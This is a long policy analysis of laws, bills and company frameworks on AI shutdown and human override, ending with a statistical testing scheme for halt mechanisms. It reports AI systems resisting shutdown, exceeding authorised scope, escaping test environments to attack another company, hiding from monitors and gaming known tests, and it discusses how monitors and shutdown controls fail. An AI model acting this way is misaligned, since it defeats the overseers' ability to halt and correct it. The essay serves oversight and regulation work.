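The robot's complexity may still make it excessively difficult for the injured man to prove his case. If so, he needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The burden of persuasion therefore starts with the injured man and can move to the developer, but only in a lawsuit about harm that has already happened.

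Under the presumption about safety rules, a court might presume that a high-risk system is defective if it breaches Article 14, but not before the article applies in December 2027 or August 2028. Under the directive, a product also isn't defective merely because a better one, including a better update, is or was available. The man can therefore use the earlier half-second halt as evidence that the developer could have made the system halt faster, but it doesn't by itself make the 3-second halt a defect.

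Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it mainly covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. A company that loses money to forged invoices would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on other national law.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. One possible cause is a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

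A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. If retraining made a model much more likely to resist shutdown, those assessments might show it. But the report doesn't have to include how long it takes to halt the model. A large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

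When a large developer makes a material change to its framework for managing catastrophic risk, SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This duty applies to changes in the document rather than changes in the AI system. The developer can give its reasons after making the change, and no official has to accept them.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its staff can shut down every copy of a model within 10 minutes, but an update makes a shutdown take up to an hour. If the developer leaves the framework unchanged, it breaks its promise, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it changes the promise to an hour, it has to publish a justification. Neither duty applies if the framework never mentioned how long a shutdown takes, so the law gives developers some reason to keep their frameworks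 vague.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that prohibition.

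Illinois's SB 315 also concerns frontier developers. A state law would protect human override better than California's does if it required someone outside the company to recheck a shutdown mechanism after a major update. An annual audit would be less useful because a weakened mechanism could be in use for most of a year before the auditor examined it.

### What the companies promise

AI companies also have voluntary safety policies. These can require a review before release, but the company writes the policy, judges whether it has complied and can change the terms.

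#### Anthropic's pause pledge

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that evaluations often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that some of the strongest safeguards might be beyond any single company, and that governments had been slow to act.

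Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes its safety goals and regular Risk Reports on its models' risks and its measures against them. The company would still consider delaying development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and there was a significant risk of catastrophe. Under the old pledge, Anthropic in effect accepted the burden of persuasion, because it promised to stop if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. The requirement to publish reports is mostly a burden of production, which is a duty to present evidence.

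Anthropic's argument about competitors is somewhat persuasive for global risks, because a pause by one company may not prevent a disaster that another company causes. It is much less persuasive for an ordinary change that weakens human override. If a company's payments agent now takes 4 minutes to halt, the company's losses are no smaller because a rival's agent takes 10.

Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's law, so the law doesn't necessarily require the company to publish a justification when it drops a promise from its voluntary policy, even if the public regards that policy as its main commitment. Anthropic did explain its reasons in this case.

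The policy also deals with sabotage by AI systems that have extensive access to an organisation's work. A model that interfered with its own shutdown would be relevant evidence of that danger. But this part of the policy concerns models that might work against their developer, and wouldn't cover new connections between services that made a system slower to halt.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can require a new review when the company significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, such as by releasing the model's weights or adding major features. The review is required only if an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies because of the change. An internal advisory group then reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to proceed, with oversight from a board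 committee.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to reduce its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. This standard of justification is fairly demanding, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the standard.

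The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists models undermining safeguards as a subject for research. Unlike the categories for biological weapons and cyberattacks, this category has no threshold that would by itself stop a release. A finding that a retrained model interfered with shutdown would therefore lead to further study but wouldn't automatically block the model's release.

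The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses shutdown more directly. It considers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. As an early safeguard, it proposes automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning. An update that made the reasoning harder to inspect would weaken this safeguard. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model.

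#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in September 2026, following the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. An agent that exceeds its scope may take actions its overseer isn't watching for, so the overseer may not know when to stop it.

OpenAI could shelve the new model without withdrawing GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release earlier that month, so customers kept what they already had. But the decision was OpenAI's own, and a company with less money or more impatient customers might have released the model despite the same test results.

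OpenAI has also published a post called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case for training could be useful before a developer retrains a model, but it wouldn't cover many other changes that weaken human override. For example, the payments developer could connect its agent to new services without any training.

### The payments update under these rules

The original payments agent pays a company's suppliers, which isn't one of the high-risk uses that the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes. Unlike the loan agent, it doesn't decide whether a person can get an essential service. In the table, we assume that an ordinary software company built the payments agent on another developer's model.

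| Instrument | Does the payments update trigger a duty? | What sort of change would? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | No | The same update to a loan agent, if it counts as a substantial modification | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Retraining a leading model in a way that undermines its developer's case on loss of control | Now, for companies that signed it |
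| EU Product Liability Directive | No, and the company can't claim its losses | A defective update that injures a person | To products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No | A substantial modification of a frontier model, or a material change to a large developer's framework | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Changes similar to those in California | From 1 January 2027 |
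| AI companies' safety policies | No | A major new feature or the release of a model's weights, under OpenAI's framework | Until the company changes its policy |

None of these rules requires the payments developer to measure how long a halt takes before releasing the update, or to tell the company that it now takes 4 minutes. Even if the developer were a large frontier company, the update would probably be too minor for the state laws and the Code, which concern catastrophic or systemic risks far more serious than a company losing a few payments.

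Some of this may be deliberate. Lawmakers have little reason to supervise every business tool, and a company can protect itself with a contract that sets a maximum halt time and lets it refuse updates that exceed it. A large bank could probably negotiate such a contract, but a small business usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, which may allow the developer to change the service at any time.

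## Proposed shutdown laws and who would have to prove compliance

Lawmakers in California and Congress have proposed rules that deal directly with shutdown. The rules would cover only the largest AI companies, so they would not apply to an ordinary payments agent. The large developer in the SB 53 example is a better test case. Its update lengthens the time needed to shut down every copy of its model from 10 minutes to an hour. Would the proposals prevent that update, and who would have to prove that it broke the law?

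### SB 1047

The California legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in August 2024. The bill mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model, and every copy or modified version the developer controlled.

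The bill did not specify a time limit for "promptly". The developer could have argued that an hour was prompt enough for a model running in several data centres. The state's attorney general, who could have sued under the bill, would have had to argue that it wasn't, because the party seeking relief typically bears the burden of persuasion.

As evidence, each developer would still have needed a written safety protocol, an independent audit every year from 2026, and a statement of compliance for the attorney general. The protocol would have had to describe when the developer would order a full shutdown and how it tested for risks from later modifications, including giving the model new tools or building it into other software. An update that connected an agent to new services, as the payments update did, would have counted as such a modification if the agent's model was large enough.

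However, those tests concerned "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. A slower shutdown would have mattered only if it made such harm more likely. A developer that materially changed its protocol would have had 30 days to publish the new version. That provision didn't require the developer to give reasons for the change, although SB 53 now does.

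#### Copies the developer doesn't control

Critics feared the bill would crush open-source AI, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. Developers can't shut down copies on someone else's computer, so requiring this would have amounted to a ban on publishing model weights. The version the legislature passed avoided this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

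The shutdown duty didn't extend to downloaded copies, so publishing a model's weights wouldn't have breached it, even though publication permanently weakens human override. A developer that slowed the shutdown of its own copies to an hour could have been in more legal trouble than one that made a full recall impossible.

The bill's other duties did cover published models. They would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and required it to consider what modified versions might do, so open-source developers still had reason to worry. These duties would have limited the total risk from a release, but they would not have made the developer explain why it needed to give up the ability to recall the model.

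#### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes his veto message, in which he agreed that the state should adopt safety protocols but rejected a solution that was not based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom also objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. It could have missed a small model used in a dangerous setting while burdening a large one used for something trivial. This is a fair criticism of a shutdown rule, because how quickly a system must be halted depends on what it is doing.

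### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 90 days to write rules for large AI companies. The rules would require each company to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

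The bill would cover a company that meets three conditions: it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, or a product that incorporates one; it offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar; and it had at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year. DHS would update these definitions every year, taking into account the burden on small businesses and how companies release their weights. As written, the bill would exempt a company that only publishes weights and hosts nothing.

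#### What a duty to maintain rules out

The duty to maintain a shutdown capability would forbid the developer from removing the shutdown mechanism or letting it stop working, but not necessarily from making it slower, because a developer that needs an hour to shut down a model still has the capability. The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown and no minimum share of copies that it must reach, and it doesn't require any comparison with an earlier version of the system.

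DHS's rules could fill some of these gaps. The bill tells DHS to consider graduated measures, from slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities to suspending it or switching customers to a backup or an earlier version. If DHS required the last measure, a developer that deleted its old model soon after an update would break the rule because it could no longer roll back.

One advantage of the word "maintain" is that it makes the duty continuous. A developer that lost the capability through an update would be in breach as soon as the update went out, and DHS wouldn't have to show that anyone had planned the loss or been harmed by it.

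But the bill excuses trivial violations, and technical defects that cause violations, if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery. Suppose the rules allowed 30 minutes for a shutdown and an update unexpectedly raised the time to an hour. If the developer discovered this six months later and fixed it within 30 days, it might have committed no violation. Because the 30 days start at discovery, a developer that never tested its shutdown would have longer to comply than one that tested every week. DHS could prevent this by requiring a test after each major update.

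#### Who would prove a violation

The bill doesn't assign the burden of proof. DHS could impose penalties of up to $2 million a day after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. In formal hearings, federal law puts the burden on whoever proposes an order, which would be DHS. The Supreme Court relied on that provision in 1994 when it rejected the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule. If these hearings counted as formal, DHS probably couldn't shift the burden to companies by regulation, so Congress would have to do it in the bill.

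DHS could subpoena documents and testimony, which would help it find test results that a company already had. A subpoena would help much less if the company had never measured how long a shutdown takes. Customers would find it even harder to learn of a weakened shutdown, because the bill exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit.

#### Emergency orders

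DHS could also order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage also counts.

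Some of these triggers are very broad. An agent briefly resisting a shutdown would qualify, even if it did no damage. But the government can't issue an order over a danger that hasn't yet produced an incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes a supporter who praises the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill mentions credible risk when it describes the capability companies might need, but doesn't make it grounds for an order.

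This matters for both cases the sponsors cite. In the first, two Anthropic models were withdrawn in June 2026, when the government used an export law because of their hacking abilities. Under the bill, dangerous abilities alone wouldn't have justified an order. In the second, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill excludes events within "structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that the attack began in a test. DHS would have had the stronger argument, since Hugging Face wasn't part of any test, but a clearer definition would avoid the dispute.

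After receiving an order, a company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider. DHS would then have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would fail. The order would stay in force in the meantime, with a penalty of up to $20 million a day for disobeying it, so a company that didn't comply during those seven days could owe up to $140 million. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Once the company confirmed that it had obeyed, DHS would have to verify this by an audit, an inspection or a similar check, so the first outside test of a shutdown mechanism might come during an emergency.

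PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists cosponsors from both parties up to 5 October 2026 but no roll-call votes. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### California's new plan

By September 2026 Newsom had returned to some of the ideas in the bill he vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the change to public alarm, especially over AI agents that left their test environments and attacked other organisations. His executive order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes in the law on subjects including a kill switch, outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the companies' safety frameworks, and wider incident reporting.

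The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out that month. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and legal system design. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

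#### Shutdown plans and state orders

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says an independent evaluator would check each company's shutdown plan. The company would have to look for ways the plan could fail. The model might resist shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere, or an outsider might get into the shutdown controls. The state could order a shutdown if danger was imminent and the company wasn't already acting.

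Testing a company's plan against possible failures is much better than confirming that the plan exists. The governor promised verification during deployment, which suggests repeated checks, but a law would need to specify how soon after an update the evaluator must check again.

Under the report's proposals, companies would also have to disclose any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Wiblin puts the deadline for most incident reports at two days, instead of the current 15. If each incident report stated when the shutdown mechanism last worked and what the developer had changed since, the reports could show how often updates weaken a mechanism that later fails.

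#### Would companies have to prove compliance?

Wiblin reports that companies would have to prove they were following the rules, and evaluators wouldn't have to prove a violation. Companies would therefore bear the burden of persuasion. If a company couldn't prove compliance, a court could bar it from any further model development until it did.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* supports part of that account, reporting that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. Neither the article nor the governor's short list of recommendations mentions the court's power to impose a condition on development. Because Wiblin strongly supports the plan and wants it to go further, legislators should rely on the report's own wording for that power.

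Even on Wiblin's account, a court would impose the condition, so a company could presumably keep developing its models until the state had brought a case and persuaded a judge to act. A licence would be stricter because the company would have to wait for permission. Still, the prospect of losing in court could make the company keep good records of its shutdown tests.

The quality of the evidence would depend on the evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The report recommends that the state should license evaluators and consider assigning them to companies. Assigning them would be stricter than the EU's railway rules, which usually let the company that wants a change choose its own assessor.

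#### Status of the plan

None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. He has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin notes that Becerra's statement left out another of the report's recommendations, a power to limit how much computing a company uses for AI research done by AI systems.

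A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Becerra could also call a special session, in which a simple majority could pass a law that took effect about three months after the session ended.

### A commission that reviews new capabilities

Another California proposal, ballot initiative 25-0034A1, would have dealt with changes more directly. It proposed a seven-member AI Safety Commission for the state's largest AI companies. According to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the initiative would mainly have required companies to submit a safety plan covering loss of human control, among other harms, and to notify the commission before expanding the capabilities of their AI systems.

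According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which estimates the cost of ballot measures, the commission would also certify companies each year based on best practices. It could revoke a certificate and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of capabilities. Fines for some violations could reach 20% of a company's California revenue, and executives who knowingly and wilfully broke certain rules could go to prison for two to six years.

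The initiative would have caught many updates before release, but its trigger was poorly suited to detecting changes that weaken human override. A developer would have had to notify the commission of a model that was better at mathematics, even if people could stop it as before. It might not have had to mention an update that raised the shutdown time from 10 minutes to an hour, because a slower shutdown isn't a new capability. The commission could also have delayed an expansion only in limited circumstances, so most would presumably have gone ahead after the company gave notice.

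The attorney general issued the official title and summary on 4 February 2026, which let supporters start collecting signatures. California still had no such commission when Newsom released his agencies' recommendations in November.

### Objections to the shutdown proposals

Companies may do no more than the legal minimum, and a developer could cite the legal limit if a customer complained about a slower shutdown. The federal bill partly addresses this by requiring DHS to reissue its rules every year. California's report recommends that state standards refer to national and international ones, which may improve over time.

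Neither answer helps much with a developer that already does better than the minimum. DHS would have to keep tightening the limit to match the best company, and the others might be unable to meet it. DHS could avoid that problem by also comparing each system with its own first approved version.

#### Customers who depend on the system

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that shutdown orders could interrupt businesses that rely on the models. The bill partly addresses this by requiring DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, any order to be proportionate to the incident, and the company to notify its users as far as practicable.

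However, the bill would let only the AI company ask DHS to reconsider an order. A hospital that had lost its shift-planning system would have no right to ask, even if it knew much more than the company about the resulting danger. Letting important customers submit evidence within the same 48 hours would be a simple improvement.

Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, argues that shutdown controls would help business. He compares them to a car's brakes, and expects developers that can stop their agents to release products faster and win customers from those that can't. But if customers could easily tell which systems were easier to stop, competition would already reward the developers of those systems, and the law would be less necessary. His argument is strongest if the law makes developers publish how well their shutdowns perform, but the bill protects what they submit from disclosure.

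#### Constitutional challenges

Wiblin expects companies to challenge California's plan on three grounds, including due process, because the state could order a shutdown before the company could defend itself. American courts have long accepted this in emergencies if a fair hearing follows. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials destroy spoiled poultry without a prior hearing because the owner could sue them afterwards. An AI shutdown could cost a company far more, so the state would need to provide a prompt review. The federal bill's seven-day procedure is a reasonable start, although DHS could reject a request by not answering it.

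Companies might also argue that an order to stop a chatbot restricts speech. The state could fairly easily defend an order to stop an agent that was breaking into computers, because its reason would have nothing to do with the views the agent expressed. An order to stop a chatbot that was spreading false claims about an election would be harder to defend.

A duty to explain an update could raise a free-speech problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A requirement to report how long a shutdown takes should be safer, because it concerns a measurement rather than a controversial opinion. The state could reduce the risk further by having developers send their reasons to a regulator instead of publishing them.

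The remaining challenge is that California would be regulating conduct in other states. Wiblin replies that California's laws can, within limits, apply to any company that does business there. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. A rule for models that companies offer in California would be easier to defend than one controlling how a Texas company uses a model internally.

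### Proof of compliance and justification of a change

The proposals differ in what the developer would have to show and in how they would treat the slower shutdown.

| Proposal | What the developer would have to show | Who would have to prove a violation | Effect on an update that slows shutdown from 10 minutes to an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A safety protocol, a yearly audit and a statement of compliance | The attorney general | Allowed if an hour was still "prompt" |
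| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing in advance, unless DHS rules required it | Probably DHS | Allowed unless DHS set a shorter limit |
| California's 2026 recommendations | That it can shut down its models and meets state standards | Nobody, if the company must prove compliance as Wiblin reports | Allowed if it met the state's standard |
| Ballot initiative 25-0034A1 | A plan good enough for yearly certification, and notice of new capabilities | Probably the commission | Notice only if the update also expanded capabilities |

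California's recommendations would place the heaviest burden on developers, but would require them to prove compliance with a standard rather than justify a change. If the state allowed an hour for a shutdown, the developer could release its update without explaining why shutdown now took 50 minutes longer. A 15-minute limit would block the update even if the extra time came from a security check that stopped attackers from shutting down a hospital's system. Under a duty to justify the change, the developer would have to give its reasons in both cases, and the security check might well be a good enough reason.

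## What a workable rule would require

A rule that made developers justify changes that weaken human override would need to specify which changes require justification, what standard the justification must meet, and who applies that standard. The rule would also have to let most routine updates through quickly, because developers release too many for anyone to examine each one.

### The trigger

If the rule covered every update, a developer that releases daily would write 365 justifications a year, mostly for changes that don't affect human override. Reviewers would soon stop reading them carefully.

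A list of the changes that count, such as retraining, new tools and wider permissions, would be easier to apply but would miss whatever its drafters didn't think of. Few lists would include a change to a usage limit, for example. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that raises the hourly limit on requests to its model because customers want more. Agents that used to stall within minutes can now run without a break, and one group uses them to destabilise a small country's government.

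The developer could also decide for itself which changes are significant, as European railways do. This is the least burdensome option, but a developer with something to hide would report very few changes.

The effect on override is a better trigger for requiring a justification. The developer would owe one unless it could show that none of the five measures of override had worsened by more than a set margin since the first approved version. The burden of proof has to fall on the developer at this stage too, because otherwise a developer that measured nothing would never owe a justification. A list could still be used to determine when the developer must measure. Publishing a model's weights should always require a justification, even without a trial, because the developer can't recall the copies.

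### Screening routine updates

Newer models aren't reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine older models with their successors on the same scenarios and reports that the violation rate fell in five successors and rose in four.

Developers also lack a dependable warning sign, so they have to test override directly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal that predicts which of a model's correct answers will become wrong after an update.

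Much of this testing can be automated. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of tests, including cases that failed before, whenever the model version or the prompt templates change. For the payments agent, these tests would halt it during a busy hour, while a bank's website is down, and after work has been passed to every connected service. A developer might tune its agent to pass tests it knows, so a reviewer should keep some secret.

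Another kind of screening checks whether an update changed more than the developer intended. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) describes a method in which the developer states the update's scope before training and publishes a hash of the statement, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the wording. The developer then runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and counts the decisions that changed outside that scope.

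In tests of updates meant for particular subjects or policies, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the stated scope. Average accuracy can miss changes outside the scope because new errors and corrections offset each other. With the medical and legal updates, accuracy outside the scope moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, although 7% to 13% of the decisions there switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A developer that retrains an agent to read foreign invoices therefore can't assume that the agent will still respond to a stop order as it did before.

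The method suits an agent that chooses whether to pay, hold or ask, but not yet open-ended chat. In chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses.

### What the developer would have to write

An update that fails the screening would need a written justification with five parts. The first is the update's purpose, stated as a benefit that somebody can check. "Suppliers get paid a day sooner" qualifies, but "a smoother experience" doesn't. The developer should list its own savings separately from its customers'.

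Next comes the effect on all five measures of override, including results from the busiest conditions in which people use the system.

The section on alternatives is the easiest to fake, because a developer can list only bad ones. The deployer or the reviewer should be able to propose another, and the developer should have to respond to it. Each proposal adds a round of correspondence, so the rule should limit how many they can make.

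Compensating safeguards reduce the harm while override is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues describe several restrictions short of shutdown, such as blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing features and prohibiting high-stakes uses. The payments developer might cap the number of payments per hour. A safeguard needs its own test, because one that runs on the same server as the halt may fail when the halt does.

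Last, the developer should state how long it takes to return to the old version, how long that will remain possible, and whether the old version can read records that the new one created. Supporting two versions is expensive, so the rule might require it for only 90 days. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to arrange fallback systems for customers in advance and to tell them by contract that access may be restricted.

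### How the burden changes the statistics

An ordinary statistical test assumes that the update did no harm and rejects that assumption only if the data clearly contradict it. Suppose a company tolerates a 2% failure rate for halts, and the developer runs 20 trials. At the usual 5% error level, the test would count against the update only if at least three halts failed. A system with a true failure rate of 6% would pass 88.5% of the time.

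A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by at least a set margin, and the developer needs enough data to reject that assumption. If the old version's halt function never failed and the margin is two percentage points, the developer has to rule out a failure rate of 2% or more in the new version.

Twenty trials without a failure come nowhere near that. If a halt fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

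q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 20, the bound is about 14%. The number of clean trials needed to rule out a given failure rate is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q), rounded up.

| Trials, all without failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance that a halt failing 6% of the time passes | Chance that a halt failing 0.1% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 29% | 98% |
| 59 | 5% | 2.6% | 94% |
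| 149 | 2% | 0.01% | 86% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically none | 5% |

The last column shows how the stricter tests burden good developers. A halt that fails once in a thousand attempts has a 14% chance of failing the 149-trial test by bad luck. Allowing one failure helps, but the developer then needs 236 trials to rule out a 2% failure rate. A halt that fails 0.5% of the time would pass that version 67% of the time, compared with 47% for the test that requires 149 trials without a failure.

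A simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, shows how much the starting assumption matters. They checked a harmful update on 32 tasks, with 512 examples per task. On one task the update was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and on the rest it was better than the old version. A rule that approved updates unless the data revealed harm released this one in 99.7% of runs. A non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any decline is within the tolerance, released it in 2.6%.

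The choice of test also affects how much a developer will want to measure. A small trial is unlikely to detect harm, so a careless developer gains by testing little under an ordinary test. A non-inferiority test removes that incentive because the same small trial would keep the update off the market.

Good updates will sometimes fail for lack of data. Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on small networks that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test examples per digit. Every proposed update failed, so the old network stayed in use. Halts are easier to test many times. At five minutes each, 149 drills take about 12 hours on one test copy, and 2,995 take about 250 hours, or roughly a day on ten copies.

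#### What the numbers assume

The drills have to be independent. If a halt fails whenever one bank's server is slow, 149 drills run on an afternoon when the server is fast are closer to one independent drill than to 149. The developer should spread the drills over different days, workloads and connected services.

The system must also behave in tests as it does in use. This is doubtful when a halt relies on the model's cooperation, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't remove the doubt.

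The developer has to define failure before testing starts, and it can't keep repeating the test until it gets a pass. A halt that fails 2% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 149 trials without a failure. If the developer tried 20 slightly different versions with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. With 100 harmful candidates, Zhang and colleagues found that uncorrected testing let one through in 97.5% of runs. Dividing the permitted error among the candidates reduced this to 3%. The rule should therefore require developers to register each attempt before running it.

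Finally, 95% confidence doesn't mean that the update is 95% likely to be harmless. That probability also depends on how common harmful updates are.

### What trials can't show

A safety case, which links each claim to evidence, can cover what drills can't establish, such as whether the clerk will notice a forged invoice or whether the test copy resembles the real system. For the payments update, the main claim might be that a halt will keep fraud losses below an amount the company has accepted. The supporting claims would be that the clerk sees a warning in time, that her order reaches every service, and that the drills included the conditions in which fraud usually happens. The developer would state what evidence would disprove each claim.

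*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for systems that keep changing. The template compares each new configuration with the previous one and includes evidence about rollback, records of who approved each release, and indicators that trigger an alert when they cross a threshold. For instance, the developer might have to reopen the safety case if any real halt took longer than halts did in drills.

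Arguments with many parts need strong evidence for each part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks, which has seven components. To have 95% confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70%. These figures assume that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. A separate argument for the same claim can raise confidence.

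#### The Nimrod review

The best-known criticism of safety cases is that their writers look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official review's finding that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

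Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, discussed the subject again in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the original manufacturers had written the safety case without help from the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base, few of whom knew it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He also complained that auditors tended to check the process instead of the argument.

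Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection to using them, although they research safety cases. They also say the evidence that safety cases work is poor, but note that most other safety activities lack good evidence too.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but he wanted them to be short, plain documents that argued that specific risks were under control, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. The paper criticises current AI safety cases for concentrating on release. It recommends that AI developers begin the safety case early in development and maintain it until they withdraw the system.

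Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers whose job is to find flaws in the argument. This is probably the most useful remedy for override, because a challenger can be asked to show a case where the halt fails, and everyone can see whether it does. The clerk should also check the description of how she uses the halt. If she never looks at the warning screen after lunch, the developer needs to know that before relying on her to see a warning.

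### Raising the standard with the stakes

One possible scale uses the numbers of trials worked out above:

| Worst credible result of a failed halt | No justification needed if trials rule out a failure rate of | Otherwise, who decides | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses that the customer has agreed to bear | 5% (59 clean trials) | The developer's internal board | The update goes out |
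| Serious losses to people who never agreed to the risk | 2% (149 clean trials) | An independent verifier | The old version stays |
| Deaths, or irreversible harm to many people | 0.1% (2,995 clean trials) | A regulator | The old version stays |

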